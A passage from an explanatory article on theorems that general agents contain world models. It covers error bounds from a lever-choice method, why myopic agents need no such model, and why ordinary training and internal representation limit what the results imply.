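√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The method offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose a lever works 70% of the time. The agent can aim to pull it 100 times and have it work either more than k times or at most k times, and its first move shows which goal it chose. A perfect agent chooses "more than k" up to k = 69 and "at most k" from k = 70, so we can infer the 70% from the value of k at which it switches.

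The formula gives the following maximum errors for an agent with δ = 0.1:

| Steps in the longest goals, n | Event with a 50% chance | Event with a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 24 points | 4.7 points |
| 101 | 7.5 points | 1.5 points |
| 1,001 | 2.4 points | 0.5 points |

With goals of 101 steps, the guarantee still allows an agent to treat the 1% event as impossible. So even a fairly general agent may be wrong about rare events, which were also the hardest for the weather models.

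Agents that pursue only immediate results need not have a world model in this sense. If one lever works 90% of the time and another 10%, the best choice is the same as it would be at 51% and 50%. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect choices of this kind give no useful bounds on the transition probabilities.

The theorem assumes a finite world with fixed rules, in which the agent sees the complete state, can reach any state from any other, and doesn't act at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes some of these conditions and extends the result to less general agents. In their own experiments, Richens and colleagues recovered accurate models from agents that were much less competent than the theorem requires.

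### Why training may not produce such agents

Both theorems apply only to agents that already succeed under a wide range of changes or goals. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this, because it reduces average error on the training distribution. The taxi network trained on shortest paths rarely handled detours, so the theorems imply nothing about its map.

Richens and Everitt say that an incentive to learn a causal model doesn't guarantee that training will produce one. An agent can't learn the model if the training data don't identify it. Together with the causal hierarchy theorem, this limits what any training method can achieve. An agent trained only on the log of the two lights would learn the same betting rule in both worlds, so it couldn't bet well in both after someone forces X on. A few trials with the switch would fix this, but a larger network or a longer log wouldn't.

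The theorems establish that someone could calculate a world model from an agent's choices over a large set of goals or changes, but they don't show what the agent's internal representation looks like. Someone could do this even if the agent were an enormous table listing the right action for every goal, which would contain no map that a probe could read. In Baker and colleagues' terms, the theorems concern what information a system carries, not the format of that information or whether the system uses it.

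A good model does not guarantee robust behavior. Richens and Everitt prove that an accurate causal model is enough to derive good decisions, but an agent that has one may still fail to derive them. The taxi network trained on random walks, for example, encoded most of the street map but still failed on some routes with many detours.
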